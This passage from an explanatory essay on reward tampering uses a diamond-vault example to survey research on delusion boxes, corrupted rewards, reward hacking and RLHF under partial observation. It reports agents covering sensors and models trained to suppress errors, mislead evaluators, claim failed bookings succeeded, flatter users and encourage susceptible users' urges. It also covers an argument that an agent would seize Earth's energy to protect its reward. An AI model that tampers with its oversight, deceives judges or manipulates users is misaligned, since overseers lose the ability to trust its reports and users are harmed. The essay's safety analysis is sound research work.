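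Many reinforcement learning systems have no fixed horizon and instead discount future reward, multiplying a point $k$ nights away by $\gamma^k$ for some $\gamma$ below 1. Guarding forever is then worth $0.95/(1-\gamma)$, and tampering is worth $\gamma^2/(1-\gamma)$ because its points start two nights later. Tampering is worth more when $\gamma^2 > 0.95$, which means $\gamma$ above about 0.975.

### The delusion box

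These sums assume an agent that maximizes points. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau asked whether agents with other aims would tamper too. Their agents are variations on AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every computable environment, gives simpler ones more weight and picks the actions with the best expected results. No computer could run AIXI, but it helps researchers study what an extremely capable agent would do.

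Ring and Orseau place a "delusion box" between the agent and the rest of the world, which they call the inner environment. At each step the agent sends an ordinary action to the inner environment and a program $d_t$ to the box. The inner environment produces an observation $o^e_t$, the box runs the program on it, and the agent receives the result, $o_t = d_t(o^e_t)$. At first the box passes observations through unchanged, but the agent can program it to show anything it likes, without penalty.

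| Agent | What it maximizes | Use of the box |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement-learning | the reward contained in its observations | outputs the maximum reward at every step |
| Goal-seeking | reaching, as early as possible, observations that count as success | outputs those observations when this is quicker than achieving the goal |
| Prediction-seeking | correct predictions of its next observation | outputs a sequence that is easy to predict |
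| Knowledge-seeking | the number of possible environments it can rule out, weighted by their prior probability | doesn't use it consistently |

The reinforcement-learning agent needs to be fairly sure that the box exists. Let $P$ be the probability it gives to this and $\bar r$ the average reward it expects per step without the box. Using the box is worth more than $P$, since the agent gets a reward of 1 whenever the box is real. Not using it is worth less than $P\bar r + (1-P)$, even if we generously assume a reward of 1 in every world without a box. The agent will therefore use the box at the latest when

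$$P > \frac{1}{2 - \bar r}.$$

With the vault's $\bar r = 0.95$, the threshold is about 0.952. For an agent that expects nothing from honest work, it is 0.5.

The goal-seeking agent is a better model of a system whose designers specified a goal instead of rewards. It still uses the box, because its definition of success refers only to observations. If producing the right observations through the box takes ten fewer steps than achieving the goal, this agent will use the box even when it assigns only about a 1 in 1,000 chance to the box existing.

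The knowledge-seeking agent behaves differently because it can't learn anything from observations it wrote itself. Once it knows that its world contains a delusion box, it can rule out all the environments without one. To narrow down the rest, it has to learn about the inner environment, and using the box blocks that information. Ring and Orseau claim only that this agent "will not consistently use" the box, so it might still use it occasionally. Their argument concerns an ideal version that already knows its environment, and they expect a learning version to behave similarly. They present all these results as statements with supporting arguments, not as theorems.

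A knowledge-seeking AI would leave the lens clear, but it wouldn't be much use to the vault's owner, because it might also leave the door open to learn what thieves do.

So far nothing can harm these agents. Ring and Orseau next let the environment read and rewrite the agent's code. They argue that, in a simplified case, the ideal reinforcement-learning agent then behaves exactly like an agent whose only aim is to keep its code unchanged. It can get the maximum reward from the box for as long as it remains the same agent, so it only has to protect its code.

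### Rewards that may be corrupt

Ring and Orseau's agents exploit the box because they know, or are fairly sure, what it does. An agent may also receive rewards that are wrong in some situations, without knowing which ones. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) formalizes this problem as a corrupt reward Markov decision process.

Each state $s$ has a true reward $\dot R(s)$ between 0 and 1, which reflects what the designers intend. The agent receives the observed reward

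$$\hat R(s) = C_s(\dot R(s)),$$

where the corruption function $C_s$ can differ from state to state. In a state where the camera works, it leaves the reward as it is. In a state where a photograph covers the lens, it turns any true reward into 1. The agent knows which state it is in but not which states are corrupt. Everitt and colleagues measure its performance by regret, the amount of true reward it misses compared with the best policy for someone who knew everything from the start.

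Their no-free-lunch theorem applies when any true reward function and any corruption function are possible. Every policy's worst-case regret is then at least half that of the worst policy. The proof pairs each world with a mirror image that looks the same to the agent. In the vault, the ordinary world might be one where the owner wants the diamond and the scoring works. In its mirror image, she wants the pedestal empty, and the equipment reverses every score before the AI receives it. Guarding for 100 nights earns 95 true points in the ordinary world and 5 in the mirror world. Leaving the door open so that the diamond always disappears earns 0 in the ordinary world and 100 in the mirror world. The AI can't tell from its observations which world it is in, so its best protection against the worst case is to toss a coin between the two policies. It then expects to lose 47.5 points in either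 world, half of the 95 that the wrong policy would lose.

Designers can conclude from the theorem, without taking the mirror world seriously as a possibility, that they need some assumption about how corruption works. As Everitt and colleagues point out, allowing every corruption function removes any connection between observed and true reward.

Suppose, reasonably, that only a few states are corrupt, that the agent can reach every state and stay there, and that high true rewards are common. An agent that maximizes observed reward can still lose nearly all the true reward available, because a corrupt state may have the highest observed reward. Everitt and colleagues show that the same can happen to an agent that maximizes expected true reward and uses observed reward only as evidence. For both agents, the average loss per step can be as high as $1 - 1/n$, where $n$ is the number of states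 that might be corrupt, or 0.99 for 100 such states.

The result for the second agent is more surprising, because this agent doesn't seek inflated rewards for their own sake. After exploring, it settles on the state that its evidence favors. But in another possible world, with the same observed rewards and at most two corrupt states, that state is nearly worthless. This is a worst-case result, and it doesn't show how often such an agent would choose so badly.

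An ordinary reinforcement learner learns about a state's reward only while it is in that state, so it has no other evidence to correct a reward that is too high. To fix this, Everitt and colleagues propose decoupled feedback, which lets the agent learn the value of one state while it is in another. Suppose that at most $q$ states are corrupt. The agent can work out all the true rewards if it can learn about each state either from one that is known to be safe or from more than $2q$ different states. In the second case it can take a majority vote, because at most $q$ of the reports can be wrong. If the agent uses rewards as evidence, its average regret then falls to zero over time.

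In the vault example, the designers could show the AI a recording of a covered lens while the AI is still in the laboratory and tell it that such a night is worth nothing. This would help an AI that treats points as evidence of what the owner wants, but an AI that simply maximizes points would still cover the lens.

Everitt and colleagues think that stories about what people value, or careful human evaluations made in a safe place, could meet these conditions. Observing a person's actions often wouldn't, because they mostly give information about states within easy reach. The result also depends on corruption coming from the agent's situation and not from the thing being evaluated. An evaluator who mistakes a glass copy for a diamond will make the same mistake in every situation, so a majority vote will give the same wrong answer.

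When such feedback isn't available, they suggest quantilisation, an idea due to Jessica Taylor. The agent doesn't go to the state with the highest observed reward. It chooses at random among all states whose observed reward is at least some threshold $\delta$. Suppose again that high true rewards are common, in the sense that at least a fraction $1 - \delta$ of states reach any threshold $\delta$, and that at most $q$ of $|S|$ states are corrupt. The chance of choosing a corrupt state is then at most $q/((1-\delta)|S|)$. A high threshold means a better reward from an honest state but a greater risk of choosing a corrupt one. The best compromise, $\delta = 1 - \sqrt{q/|S|}$, limits the average regret per step to

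$$1 - \left(1 - \sqrt{q/|S|}\right)^2.$$

If 0.1% of states are corrupt, this is about 0.06.

Everitt and colleagues illustrated this on a small grid where one corrupt tile had an observed reward of 1 but a true reward of 0. With four goal tiles worth 0.9 each, Q-learning, a standard learning method, spent almost all its time on the corrupt tile and averaged 0.92 in observed reward but 0.01 in true reward. A quantilising agent with a threshold of 0.8 had about the same observed reward but averaged 0.77 in true reward. With only one goal tile, its true reward fell to 0.05, well below the 0.45 it would get by choosing evenly between the goal and the corrupt tile. With a threshold of 0.2, the true reward in that setting was 0.38. Results varied widely between runs.

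Quantilisation is harder to apply to whole plans. If 1,000 plans for the vault would earn at least 90 points and only one of them involves the photograph, a maximizer will choose that one, while a quantilising AI will choose it 1 time in 1,000. But an AI could cover the lens with different photographs, using different tape, at different times of night, and counting each variation as a separate plan could make tampering the most common choice. Everitt and colleagues recognize this problem. Their general version ensures that the plans it samples draw their reward from different states, but they consider it unsuitable for practical use.

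All these results assume that the agent knows exactly which state it is in and can't change how a state corrupts reward. Everitt and colleagues list relaxing each assumption as an open problem. Their example of an agent that violates the second assumption is one that builds its own delusion box. The vault's AI violates the first, since it knows the state only through the camera.

### Testing what the reward is about

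An agent may not know at first that its reward depends on the image and not the diamond. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argue in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* that a sufficiently advanced agent has reason to find out. When people send an agent a large reward because something in the world satisfies them, the agent has to work out what satisfied them. It may conclude that it was the sending of the reward itself, and Cohen and colleagues argue that "no observation can refute that". They describe this as a failure to distinguish the message from its referent.

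In a popular article for The Conversation, Cohen and Hutter give an example much like the vault. A magic box displays a number between 0 and 1 for how good the world is. A camera films the display, and the agent tries to maximize the number it receives as its reward. All its past rewards have matched both the number on the box and the number seen by the camera, so it can't tell which its future rewards will follow. It can test this by putting a piece of paper with a different number between the box and the camera. The reward will match the paper, not the box, so from then on the agent will try to maximize what the camera sees.

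An agent can find a case where the reward differs from the number on the box, but never one where the reward differs from the number it receives, because that number is the reward.

Cohen and Hutter say that a rational agent would run such a test if doing so didn't risk much reward. We can work out what this means in the vault. Suppose the AI gives probability $x$ to the hypothesis that points follow the image and $1 - x$ to the hypothesis that they follow the diamond itself. It spends two nights fixing the photograph and then hides the diamond for one night. If it scores on that night, points follow the image, and it will have 98 points after 100 nights. If it doesn't, it puts the diamond back and guards for the remaining 97 nights, which gives it 92.15 points. The test is worthwhile when

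$$98x + 92.15(1 - x) > 95,$$

so $x$ has to be above about 0.49. Over 1,000 nights, however, the same calculation gives about 0.056, and over 10,000 nights about 0.006. The test always costs the same 2.85 points, while the possible gain grows with the horizon. An agent that plans far enough ahead will find it worth checking even a hypothesis that it considers very unlikely.

Cohen and Hutter also argue that the agent would then protect its reward. It can always use more energy to make it slightly more likely that the camera will keep seeing a 1, for example by protecting the camera from asteroids or from people who want to remove the paper. They conclude that a sufficiently advanced agent would compete with humanity for all the usable energy on Earth and win. This conclusion requires much more than the four premises, because the agent must also care about a very long future and be able to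 gain that much power despite people's opposition.

The step from the test to tampering can also be questioned. Cohen and Hutter assume that the agent has no strong initial conviction about which number matters. An agent convinced from the start that the number on the box matters might treat the number on the paper as a false reading and keep trying to raise the one on the box, just as a person who has tampered with a bathroom scale doesn't believe she has lost weight. Bill Hibbard's proposal in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* aims for an agent like this, whose goal refers to the state of the world according to its model.

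### Objections to the premises

The premise that reward is a function of observations fails when designers can read the latent state directly. Luo and colleagues could do so in their simulator, and a chess program can score the board itself, because the relevant part of the world in each case is a data structure that can be read without a sensor. Designers of a system that guards a physical diamond don't have this option. Any person, instrument or program that scores the system has to receive some signal from the vault, and the AI may be able to affect that signal.

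Secure hardware can prevent only some kinds of sabotage. The owner could put the camera in a steel case, seal the cable and have the camera sign each image cryptographically so that the judge would notice any alteration. These measures work against altered software, but a signature only proves that the image came from this camera. It would be equally valid for an image of a photograph or a glass copy of the stone. To prevent such substitutions, the owner would have to protect everything between the stone and the judge, including the light and the space in front of the lens.

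She may well succeed if the AI can operate only locks and alarms. But her result depends on what that AI can do, so she will need to check it again whenever she gives the AI new equipment or it learns to persuade a guard to act for it. Some abilities are also hard to take away because the task requires them. If the AI controls the lights so that it can spot intruders, it can also dim them to make a fake look real.

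Tampering can also lose the AI more points than it gains. Over 100 nights, tampering gains the AI nothing if covering the lens takes five nights instead of two. A fixed delay like this deters only agents with short horizons, since over 1,000 nights covering the lens would have to take at least 50. A risk of failure is a better deterrent. If an attempt has a probability $f$ of ending all further points, then over 100 nights tampering earns more than guarding only when $98(1 - f) > 95$, so $f$ must be below about 3%. For tampering to earn more over any number of nights, $f$ must be below 5%, because guarding already earns 95% of the possible points. Inspections could create such a risk.

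The same measure would be much less effective for a harder task. An agent that succeeds honestly half the time can gain from tampering over a long enough period, even when the attempt has a 49% chance of failing permanently.

Limited search may protect the owner even when tampering would earn more reward. Suppose the AI learns by trial and error and reaches for the lens at random on 1 night in 100. It will do so two nights running only about once in 10,000 pairs of nights. The other times, it will lose a night's points and get nothing in return, so training will make it less likely to reach for the lens again. But an AI with a good world model that includes the camera doesn't need to find the plan by chance, because it can predict what a photograph would do before it has ever moved the arm. Better prediction and planning make an AI a better guard, but they also weaken this protection.

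The most far-reaching objection is to the assumption that agents pursue reward. Alex Turner, in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), argues that training with reward doesn't generally produce an agent that aims at reward. He calls an agent a reward optimizer if it reliably prefers getting the reward without completing the task to completing the task without getting the reward. In the vault, a reward optimizer would prefer an empty pedestal with a photograph over the lens, which earns a point, to a real diamond with a broken camera, which earns nothing.

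Turner bases this on how training works. After a reward, the algorithm adjusts the network so that the decisions that led to the reward become more likely in similar situations. If the vault's AI earned its points by noticing intruders and closing doors, it will become better at noticing intruders and more inclined to close doors. This process doesn't automatically make the AI think about points. In Turner's example, a trainer presses a button whenever an AI puts trash in a trash can. The AI might well understand the button, but its training has reinforced dealing with trash, so it has no evident reason to press the button itself.

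He anticipates the reply that training selects for high reward and so must produce agents that want it. He answers that training selects just as strongly for everything that accompanies reward. If the only rewarded object in a maze is also the only red one, selecting for reward also selects for reaching red objects. Human evolution selected for reproductive success, yet people mostly pursue other things.

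Some learning methods have also been proven to converge on the policy with the highest reward, but Turner points out that the proofs assume extensive exploration, and a real agent that tried every action would soon destroy itself. He adds that an agent that already cares about putting the trash away has a reason not to press the button, because it can foresee that doing so would reinforce button pressing and that it would then stop putting the trash away.

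In 2023 Turner limited the essay to model-free policy gradient methods, which adjust a policy directly without planning through a model of the world. He accepts that AIXI is a reward maximizer, though he doubts this matters in practice. He expects intelligent agents to have some weaker interest in reward, and he allows that training on many different tasks may reinforce thinking about reward, because reward is what the tasks have in common. If an agent might press the button by accident early in training, he recommends keeping the button out of its reach until it can understand the consequences.

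A commenter on Turner's later essay *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* (2024) replied that some working systems do maximize reward directly. Programs like AlphaGo search for the moves with the best outcome and then train a network to imitate the results of the search. The commenter expects future AI systems to develop similarly. Turner agreed with much of this. But AlphaGo searches over positions on a Go board, and its moves can't affect the computer that keeps score, so it can pursue reward without being able to tamper with it. The objection to Turner applies fully only to a planner whose model includes its own sensor channel.

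Turner's argument is a good reason not to assume that a trained agent will aim at reward, but it doesn't show that a perception-based reward is safe. Training could equally well have produced an AI that cares about images of the diamond, since images and diamonds always occurred together until the AI had the arm. Such an AI might cover the lens without any interest in points, as Ring and Orseau's goal-seeking agent uses its box without receiving any reward. The fourth premise is therefore narrower than necessary, because the argument only requires that the agent pursue something the channel can fake. Whether the agent pursues such a thing depends on what training has reinforced, and the owner can't tell that from the score.

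### What "every" covers

For any reward computed from observations, however complicated, some sequence of observations earns the maximum. An agent with enough control over its observations to produce that sequence can collect the full reward whatever happens to the diamond. So no such reward can guarantee that every agent pursuing it, however capable, will also pursue the goal. Having a person judge the observations doesn't change this if the agent can also control what the person sees. A constant reward removes the incentive to tamper, but it also removes any incentive to guard the diamond.

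Skalse, Howe and colleagues define the missing guarantee precisely in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022). They call a substitute reward unhackable if increasing its expected total can never decrease the expected total of the true reward. They show that leaving out terms or ignoring fine distinctions usually doesn't produce such a reward. The vault's reward is unhackable for an AI that can only guard more or less well, because every extra point then comes from an extra night with the diamond. If the AI also has the arm, it can raise its score from 95 to 98 while the owner has the diamond on fewer nights.

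Every perception-based reward fails for some possible agent and some possible channel, but not every agent with such a reward will tamper. A particular agent may not be able to reach that channel, may find that tampering takes more resources than it is worth, may never think of it, or may care about the diamond itself. If an owner's AI has no arm and plans no more than 40 nights ahead, she can base its reward on the camera's output without giving it a reason to cover the lens. This relies on the limits of that AI, so the same reward may fail with its successor.

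## Rewards tied to what a human perceives

When a person awards the vault's point, the sensor channel includes her perception and judgment. The image reaches her screen, she notices some of what it shows, she forms a belief about the diamond, and then she decides whether to award the point. An AI can raise its score at any of these stages. It can cover the lens so that the wrong image reaches her, clutter the scene so that she overlooks an open door, give her an innocent explanation for the door, or please her so much that she stops asking questions. The four-premise argument applies to this longer channel just as it does to a camera, and no one can physically shield a person's attention from tampering as they could a camera.

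Most rewards of this kind come from reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. People compare examples of an AI's behavior, a second program learns to predict their choices, and its predictions serve as the reward. Earlier theory of RLHF assumed these people see everything that matters.

### The return as the judge sees it

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, worked out what happens without that assumption. In their model the AI knows the full state and the human doesn't. Let $\vec s$ be everything that happens in an episode and $G(\vec s)$ its true return, the total reward it deserves by the human's own standards. She sees only the observations $\vec o$ that $\vec s$ produces. Her belief $B(\vec s' \mid \vec o)$ is the probability she gives to each possible course of events $\vec s'$ after seeing them, and she values the episode at its expected return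 under that belief:

$$G_{\text{obs}}(\vec s) = \sum_{\vec s'} B(\vec s' \mid \vec o)\, G(\vec s').$$

When the human compares two episodes, she tends to choose the one that looks better to her, and the bigger the difference, the more reliably she chooses it. Lang and colleagues prove that if a given state always produces the same observation, standard RLHF with unlimited comparisons learns $G_{\text{obs}}$, apart from a constant that makes no difference. RLHF therefore selects the policy with the highest $J_{\text{obs}}$, the average of $G_{\text{obs}}$ over the policy's episodes, whereas the human would want the policy with the highest $J$, the average of $G$.

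She can err in two directions, and Lang and colleagues measure each separately:

$$E^+ = \max(0,\; G_{\text{obs}} - G), \qquad E^- = \max(0,\; G - G_{\text{obs}}).$$

$E^+$ is how much she overestimates an episode and $E^-$ how much she underestimates it. A bar over either one marks its average under a policy. The two failures are then defined by comparison with a reference policy, normally the one that is truly best:

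- A policy shows deceptive inflation if it has a higher $\bar E^+$ and a higher $J_{\text{obs}}$ than the reference. It looks better, and the human overestimates it more.
- A policy shows overjustification if it has a lower $\bar E^-$ and a lower $J$ than the reference. The human underestimates it less, but it achieves less.

Lang and colleagues illustrate overjustification with a doctoral student who meets an adviser for an hour each week. The student could report on last week's work in 15 minutes and spend the rest of the hour on what to do next. Reporting for the full hour would inform the adviser better, but the student would be worse off because no time would be left for planning.

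Their main theorem is that whenever the best-looking policy isn't truly best, and the truly best policy isn't best-looking, the best-looking one must show at least one of these failures. The reason is short. For every policy,

$$J_{\text{obs}} - J = \bar E^+ - \bar E^-.$$

Switching from the truly best policy to the best-looking one raises $J_{\text{obs}}$ and lowers $J$, so the left side increases. The right side must increase too, so $\bar E^+$ rises or $\bar E^-$ falls. A rise in $\bar E^+$ together with the higher $J_{\text{obs}}$ is deceptive inflation, and a fall in $\bar E^-$ together with the lower $J$ is overjustification. This holds even if the AI does not intend to deceive anyone.

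### A hidden error message

In an example from Lang and colleagues, an AI has to install graphics drivers and then CUDA, a package that needs them. The human sees only a log. If the AI attempts the CUDA installation normally, the log shows whether it succeeded. The AI can instead add an instruction that suppresses error messages. Then, if the installation fails, the log looks the same as if the AI had stopped after the drivers.

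Installing the drivers is worth 1 and installing CUDA another 10. A failed attempt to install CUDA subtracts 5. Suppose that hiding the failure subtracts another 5, and that CUDA installs successfully half the time. An honest attempt is then worth 3.5 on average, and an attempt with errors suppressed is worth 1. Now suppose that a human who sees a log with no mention of CUDA thinks there is only a 10% chance that it hides a failure. She values that log at $0.9 \times 1 + 0.1 \times (-9) = 0$, but she values a visible failure at −4. The attempt with errors suppressed therefore looks to her as if it is worth 5.5 on average, so RLHF trains the AI to hide its errors.

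A more suspicious human would prevent this. With these numbers, the AI does better to leave errors visible once she puts the chance of a hidden failure above 50%. But suspicion can cause a different problem, called overjustification. If CUDA installs successfully only one time in five, the AI should stop after the drivers and collect a reward of 1. A human who puts the chance of a hidden failure at 60% values the resulting silence at −5. An open attempt at CUDA looks better to her, even though it is worth −1 on average, so training favors an attempt that the AI should not make.

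Their companion example has the same structure but a different cause. The AI installs a software library whose normal log records only errors, so a successful installation leaves the log empty. If the human doubts that an empty log means success, the AI learns to switch on a long, detailed log that she would rather not read.

### The photograph and the floodlight

Both failures can happen in the vault. The true return is the number of nights the diamond is there, and the return as judged is the number of nights the person at the monitor judges safe.

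Over 100 nights, the AI still earns 95 points for guarding the diamond and 98 for covering the lens. When the image is clear, the judge is right about every guarded night. If the AI covers the lens and leaves the doors open every night, she counts 98 nights as safe, although the owner has no diamond on any of them.

Overjustification can occur only when honest work looks worse than it is. Suppose the vault is dim, and on 15 of the 95 nights when the diamond is there, the judge can't see it and withholds her approval, so she judges only 80 nights safe. The AI could turn on a floodlight, which would show her the pedestal clearly but would also help thieves find their way. The diamond would then survive only 90 nights, but she would judge all 90 safe.

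| Policy over 100 nights | Nights with the diamond ($J$) | Nights judged safe ($J_{\text{obs}}$) | Overestimate ($\bar E^+$) | Underestimate ($\bar E^-$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guarding, clear image | 95 | 95 | 0 | 0 |
| Covered lens, doors open | 0 | 98 | 98 | 0 |
| Guarding, dim image | 95 | 80 | 0 | 15 |
| Guarding with a floodlight | 90 | 90 | 0 | 0 |

The AI with the floodlight tells no lies and leaves the judge with an accurate picture. The owner is still worse off on five nights in a hundred, because the AI's score depends on what the judge can confirm. An owner who tests only for deception would miss this problem.

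### Correcting for what the judge believed

Standard RLHF goes wrong partly because it treats a person's approval as a judgment of what the AI did, when she is judging what she thinks it did. A learning algorithm that was given her beliefs could correct for the difference. Lang and colleagues tested this with a simulated human in four versions of their installation examples. Standard RLHF missed the best policy in all four. The corrected method found it in three, although they attributed one of those successes to luck.

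Lang and Forré (2025) develop the idea further in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*. They describe an early experiment in which an AI had to grasp a ball with a simulated robot hand. The evaluators watched on video and sometimes approved when the hand was only in front of the ball. If the AI had known that the evaluators believed the hand was holding the ball, it could have attributed their approval to grasping.

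Nobody holds a probability for every possible course of events in a complicated world, so Lang and Forré assume that people think in features, such as "the diamond is there" or "the lens is covered". Let $\lambda_\omega$ be how strongly feature $\omega$ is actually present in an episode, $\epsilon_\omega$ how strongly the human believes it to be present, and $R_\omega$ how much she values it. Then

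$$\text{true return} = \sum_\omega \lambda_\omega R_\omega, \qquad \text{her rating} = \sum_\omega \epsilon_\omega R_\omega.$$

The learner receives her ratings, is assumed to know $\lambda$ and $\epsilon$, and solves for $R$.

Suppose the vault's owner values the diamond's presence at 1 and a covered lens at −1. On an ordinary night she sees the diamond and rates the night 1. On a night when the photograph covers the lens, she believes the diamond is there and the lens is clear, so she gives a 1 again. A standard learner would conclude that photographs earn points. A learner that knows what she believed concludes from both nights that she values the diamond at 1, and it can work out that the diamond was missing on the second night.

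The AI still can't tell what value the human places on covered lenses, because she has never believed she was looking at one. Her ratings fit a value of −1, but they also fit +5, which would lead the AI to tape over the lens. Lang and Forré give the example of a programmer who rates code without noticing a security hole in it, so her ratings don't rule out that she likes security holes.

They call this leftover the ambiguity. It contains every change to the return function that would leave all her ratings unchanged. They write it as $\Lambda(\ker \mathcal E \cap \mathcal V)$, where $\mathcal V$ is the set of values she might have, $\mathcal E$ turns values into ratings and $\Lambda$ turns them into true returns. The ambiguity disappears if the combinations of features she has believed in can be added and scaled to give every combination that can really occur. For the programmer, one more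 piece of code is enough if it has a security hole that she notices, even though she still misreads the other piece. The vault's owner would need one night on which the photograph is plainly visible.

More examples don't always help. In the CUDA case, a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the AI suppressed errors. Lang and colleagues point out that the human's choices then determine only an average of the two outcomes' values, so a learner could learn values that reward suppression. The only way to prevent this is to show the human something that distinguishes the two outcomes.

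The larger difficulty is knowing what people believe. Lang and colleagues prove that when no ambiguity remains, small mistakes about the human's beliefs cause only small mistakes about her values, but a designer's mistakes about her beliefs may be large. Lang and Forré suggest building the belief model from a large pretrained AI, whose internal concepts might be rich enough to include the human's. They present this as a preliminary proposal and do not test it experimentally. The same model would also let a human simulator output what she would conclude, so it matters a great deal whether training uses the model to correct her ratings or to anticipate them.

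### Trained to convince

The theory describes what training on partial observations would select if it ran to completion. Two experiments from 2024 tested what such training does in practice. Both used language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, far weaker than those of 2026, so the results are best read as early demonstrations of a mechanism.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) studied what evaluators notice. One model answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers, and another wrote programs. The team hired 35 people, many of them teachers, writers and editors, to check the answers, and 10 students of computer science or electronic engineering to check the programs. Evaluators had three minutes per answer or ten minutes per program, and the team paid them more for correct decisions. They judged outputs from before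 and after RLHF without being told which outputs came from which stage.

For the questions, the training reward came from a model of human judgments, either on this task or on chatbot answers in general. For the programs, Wen and colleagues first watched people check code and found that they write two or three simple tests, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests available.

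| Task and reward | Change in approval (points) | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs that evaluators accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific judgments | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general preferences | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | up 18.3 points |

The outputs became barely more correct. Each question had only two possible answers, so random guessing would have been wrong half the time, and the evaluators in the first row ended up wrong more often than that. The trained models selected or invented supporting evidence. Their programs were harder to read and passed the tests that evaluators wrote but failed others.

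Nobody had told the models to mislead anyone. The result for programs is somewhat less surprising than the others, since the models were explicitly rewarded for programs that passed two easy tests. But this reward's correlation with the evaluators' verdicts was 0.59, close to the 0.63 correlation between evaluators, so it was a fair approximation of a hurried human's judgment.

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which had already been through safety training, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. One setting resembled the earlier example of the hidden error message, but in a system that people might actually use. The model had to book a ticket with a tool that returned an error. The user couldn't see the tool and tended to give a bad rating when told about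 the error. Within a few rounds of training, the model was claiming that the booking had succeeded or suggesting that the trip might not be a good idea.

In another setting, users told a therapy chatbot about urges such as wanting to return to drugs. Williams and colleagues varied how many users rewarded the chatbot for encouraging these urges. When only 2% did, the chatbot learned to recognize those users from their descriptions and encouraged them, but kept giving the others sensible advice. An owner who samples conversations at random would mostly see the sensible advice. The trained models also often scored no worse than before training on standard tests for flattery and toxic language. Adding safety examples to the training had little effect. Filtering the training conversations with another model worked better but sometimes led to subtler manipulation.

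Language models simulated all of these users, and the researchers specified that the susceptible ones were gullible or overdependent. The experiment shows that a model can learn through training to identify such people if they exist and their messages reveal their susceptibility, but it can't show how many there are.

Something similar has happened with real users, though without a controlled comparison. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes sycophancy as the single-minded pursuit of human approval, often by exploiting evaluators' quirks instead of improving the answers. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), a GPT-4o update released to ChatGPT users on April 25, 2025 made the model noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days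 later.

A 2025 post on OpenAI's user forum, titled *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, quotes the company's explanation that it uses signals such as thumbs-up and thumbs-down in training and had "focused too much on short-term feedback". OpenAI's announcement of the withdrawal, also titled *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, promises to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. That should help with advice people come to regret, but not with errors they never discover, since a user who never learns that the model misinformed her stays satisfied.

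### How persuasive current models are

These cases leave open how far a capable AI could change a judge's beliefs just by talking to her. The best recent measurement is in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which reports four experiments run between October 2025 and May 2026, with 6,923 people and nearly 19,000 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes with a partner who tried to persuade them, and rated their agreement again. Nobody told them whether the partner was a person or one of several leading models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4.

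Compared with a chat about a neutral topic, the AI shifted opinions by an average of 13.9 points in the first two experiments. Ordinary people shifted them by 4.7 points. Elite debaters, including four world champions, shifted them by 8.3 points after choosing the topics and preparing for about eight hours, with cash prizes at stake. When 43 of the debaters returned after practicing against the AI and studying what it would have said in their place, they reached 9.7 points. In the fourth experiment, where participants could donate part of a £1 bonus to a charity, the AI raised donations by 21 pence and professional fundraisers raised them by 7 pence.

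Most of the AI's advantage seems to come from volume. It wrote about 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 in a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, and the number of checkable claims it made per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. So an owner who lets her AI explain a suspicious image could reasonably insist on short, slow messages, though the AI would still be as persuasive as a champion debater.

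The most important finding for a human judge is that whether participants felt that a partner had made things up was almost unrelated to the share of the partner's claims that were false (a correlation of 0.05). False claims were also associated with about as much persuasion as true ones.

The effects also faded. Among people whom the team reached again, typically ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. This fading is less reassuring for rewards than for elections, because a judge can give the AI its reward before the effect fades.

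Hackenburg and colleagues instructed their models to persuade, so their experiments measure how well the models can persuade, not how inclined they are to do it. Their participants also gave opinions on policy, whereas Wen and colleagues paid people to find errors. The two studies suggest that current models could mislead a hurried judge if training rewarded it. Neither study measures how often they do so in ordinary use.

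### Why keep a human judge

An instrument can't fully replace the person at the monitor, because it can only apply a criterion that somebody has already written down. Suppose the AI notices a tunnel under the vault and moves the diamond to another safe for the night. The camera shows an empty pedestal, so a program awards no point, but a person who learns what happened sees that the AI did what the owner wanted. The values that Lang and Forré try to recover exist only in people, so any replacement for the person has to get them from human judgments at some stage.

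Most of the failures above are also errors people made while judging under poor conditions. In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, the correct answers that revealed the evaluators' mistakes came from other people, who had read the same passages without a time limit. People who look for longer can catch many of the errors that people miss in a three-minute check.

A person can also look from somewhere other than the camera. Lang and colleagues mention combining many easily collected judgments from partial observations with a few from full observations, which are harder to collect. In the vault, the owner could make four surprise visits in 100 nights and give no point whenever she finds the lens covered. Covering it would then earn about 94 points on average, less than the 95 from guarding. Surprise visits are hard to arrange when the AI runs the locks, so she would need a door it doesn't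 control.

What the owner knows about the AI can make up for what she can't see. Lang and colleagues note that a perfect reasoner who knew the AI's policy exactly would give correct feedback on average even with no observations, because she could work out how well the policy does. Nobody is in that position, but it is practical to give the owner some knowledge of what the AI does. If she learned from a record of the robot arm's movements that it had spent two nights at the camera, she would no longer trust a perfect image of a diamond.

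Lang and colleagues suggest letting the human ask the AI about whatever matters to the reward, which would bring her closer to seeing everything. It would also give the AI another way to influence her, and Hackenburg's participants could hardly tell true claims from false ones when they had only the conversation to go on. Questions are most useful to a judge who can check some of the answers, by opening the vault or by asking a second person who has been inside and hasn't talked to the AI.

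## Rewards tied to what the AI itself perceives

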